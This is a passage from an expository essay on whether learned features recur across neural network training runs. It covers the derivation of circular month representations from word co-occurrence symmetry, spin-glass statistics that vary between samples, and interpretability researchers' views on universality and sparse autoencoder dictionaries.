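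A theory would also be easier to build if features recurred across training recipes. Filomeno's *Typicality of Dynamics and Laws of Nature* discusses statistical patterns in physics that hold for most of the possible underlying dynamics, so explaining them doesn't require the exact laws. Similarly, if a feature appears with many optimizers and architectures, a theory of it can probably omit most of their details.

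### From word counts to a circle of months

The best existing example of such a theory explains how language models represent the months of the year. In many models, these representations lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives this circle from how often words appear near each other.

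They prove their results for word embeddings, simple models that give each word a fixed list of numbers and learn only from which words occur together. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and let P_i and P_j be their individual frequencies. The relevant quantity is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)].

Each entry in a table of word pairs is zero if the two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they occur together twice as often. Earlier work showed that word embeddings learn the strongest patterns in this table. Specifically, each coordinate of the embedding is an eigenvector of the table, scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

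The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Assume that M depends only on how far apart two months are. January and March then have the same value as June and August, and each row of the 12-by-12 table is the row above it shifted by one place. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and text from Wikipedia follows it closely.
2. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves. The slowest rises and falls once a year, the next twice a year, and so on. Each comes as a sine and a cosine of equal strength.
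3. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially as months get further apart, slower waves have larger eigenvalues. The two strongest coordinates of month m are therefore proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which place the months on a circle.

The faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. For many evenly spaced words, the variance along the nth wave is proportional to

1/(1 + π²n²σ²)

where σ is the distance over which co-occurrence falls off, measured in half-years. If σ is 1, the twice-yearly wave has 27% of the variance of the yearly one, and the next has 12%. This is why a two-dimensional plot shows a circle and a three-dimensional one shows a wavy loop.

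By the same reasoning, historical years form an open curve instead of a loop, because they have a beginning and an end, and places form a curved sheet. The theory also predicts how well a linear readout can recover a date or a location from the strongest coordinates. Doubling the number of coordinates should roughly halve the squared error for dates, but halving the error for places should take about four times as many coordinates.

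Karkada and colleagues also tried to break the circle by deleting the information that seemed to produce it. They took a table for 25,000 words and removed the co-occurrences between months, which make up only 144 of its 625 million entries. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which has other meanings.)

The circle survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". In the model, the eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the effect of deleting the month entries stays the same size, so with enough seasonal words the deletion becomes negligible. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months recovered their order, but adding the number words from "one" to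 "seventeen" did not.

This partly answers Weaver. The circle is organized, and networks can use it to work out which month comes five months after November. Yet the circle comes from many weak associations, few of which matter individually.

The theory also predicts the distances and angles between the months, so these should recur across seeds. Rotating the whole embedding doesn't change them, and no point on the circle is special because the sine and cosine are equally strong. Two runs could therefore have the same circle in different orientations. A sparse autoencoder would need several features to cover the circle, and different seeds might divide it in different places. That would produce unstable features in a recurring subspace, as in GPT-2, although nobody has shown that GPT-2's unstable features arise this way.

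The predictions also match text-embedding models and large language models well, but the evidence for these models is empirical. Large models adjust a word's representation to its context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, which the theory does not explain. The theory is a good account of how some representations are arranged, but it does not cover concepts arranged in a hierarchy or derive the circuits that use the circle.

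Recurrence contributed only modestly to this success. Similar shapes in many models suggested that there was something general to explain, but the derivation starts from the symmetry of the word counts and does not use the agreement between runs.

### Calculating the odds when runs differ

A statistical theory can also succeed when samples differ. The standard example is a mean-field spin glass, in which every pair of spins interacts with its own random strength.

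Take one sample and record the state of its N spins, each +1 or −1, at two widely separated times. The overlap between the two states is

q = |s_1 s'_1 + s_2 s'_2 + ... + s_N s'_N| / N

where s and s' are the spins in the two states. It is 1 if the states are identical (or exact opposites) and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Now choose some value between 0 and 1, and let Y be the probability that two states of this sample, drawn independently, have an overlap above it.

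At low temperatures, Y differs from sample to sample, and making the samples larger does not help. Mézard, Parisi and colleagues nevertheless calculated in 1984 how it varies. If y is the average of Y over all samples, then the average of Y² is y/3 + 2y²/3. Subtracting y² gives

Var(Y) = y(1 − y)/3

and dividing by y² gives a relative variance of (1 − y)/(3y). For y = 0.5 this is 1/3, in a sample of any large size. The relative variance of a yes-or-no outcome with the same average would be exactly three times as large. So Y is not self-averaging, but the amount by which it varies follows a simple law.

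Other properties of the same model, such as its free energy per spin, do self-average, and one theory covers both kinds of property. The original calculation used the replica method, which Aubin calls a powerful heuristic, and mathematicians have since proved much of the theory.

A statistical theory therefore does not require features to recur across runs. In the two-unit student, for example, the symmetry of the problem gives the odds of each outcome. For modular addition, the strength of each frequency in the starting weights helps predict whether it will survive. A more ambitious theory might predict how the share of successful runs grows with model size in tasks where runs form two clusters.

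A statistical theory of features needs more than typicality. Goldstein points out that a measure of typicality serves only to identify exceptions rare enough to ignore, so whether it assigns an event 1/2 or 3/4 makes no difference. For a feature that appears in half of all runs, a statistical theory would have to give 1/2 rather than 3/4. Typicality can still apply to a large collection of runs, since the feature will appear in close to half of the runs in nearly every such collection. Crane and Wilhelm describe a comparable result in one interpretation of quantum mechanics, where typical starting conditions of the universe lead to the observed frequencies of experimental outcomes.

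Testing such predictions requires many training runs. Measuring a probability near 50% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 100 runs. Ten runs could not reliably distinguish a theory that predicts 40% from one that predicts 60%.

The spin glass shows that a theory of varying outcomes is possible, but not that networks resemble spin glasses. Huang and Deng note that early comparisons between the two relied on assumptions, such as independence between variables, that researchers have not verified for practical networks.

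### What researchers conclude from universality

Simon and colleagues are the most optimistic about theory. They consider universal behaviour "very encouraging" and expect a "mechanics" of learning that predicts coarse statistics of training, representations and performance. They don't expect it to describe everything, since a theory as detailed as the thing it describes would be useless. They also accept that it would be too low-level to explain what features mean. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, which is why people train networks to do it. They leave meaning to interpretability research, which they compare to biology, and hope that mechanics and interpretability will help each other.

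They don't claim that recurring features already have a theory. Their open problems include how to define a feature formally and in what sense differently trained models learn similar representations.

Some interpretability researchers have hoped for something more detailed, such as the group Paulo and Belrose quote as aiming to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might make it possible to check that a model will never lie. That aim assumes that each network has one correct list of features. Disagreement between dictionaries trained on the same network is evidence against this assumption, but it isn't conclusive, because standard sparse autoencoders can also disagree on artificial data that has a correct list.

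Two runs could each have a single true set of features and share only half of them. The same subspaces could also recur in every run without there being one right way to divide them into features, so evidence for universality is not necessarily evidence that each network has a single true set.

Paulo and Belrose prefer to treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. In their view, researchers look for useful ways to divide activation space into categories and subcategories. Several divisions can be equally useful, which fits the disagreement between seeds well. If the divisions are partly a matter of convenience, a theory should predict what all the good ones have in common, such as the subspaces they cover or how well a dictionary of a given size can reconstruct the activations. "Useful" could become too easy a standard, so it helps to say in advance what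 a dictionary is supposed to be useful for.

A follower of Weaver would object that all of this misses how the parts work together. In a hypothetical circuit, an early head can send its signal in form A or form B, and a later head can read only one of the two. In one ensemble of networks, the two heads always match, and half the networks use each form. In another, each head's form is set independently at random, so half the networks are broken. Every average over single heads is the same in both ensembles, so someone who knew only that each form occurs half the time could not tell which networks work.

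This objection is serious for theories that average over parts one at a time, but weaker for theories that include relationships between parts. In the example, the share of networks with matching heads is also a statistic, and it is 100% in one ensemble and 50% in the other. The overlaps that describe the two-unit student are relationships between units, and Karkada and colleagues start from pairs of words.

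Choosing which relationships to use is difficult because there are so many. A network with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A statistical theory is practical only if a small number of these determine the rest. Seven overlaps are enough for the two-unit student, and pairs of words explain much of the circle of months. Theorists have also studied how induction heads form in simplified models, but nobody has found a comparably small set of relationships for the circuits of a full-sized language model.
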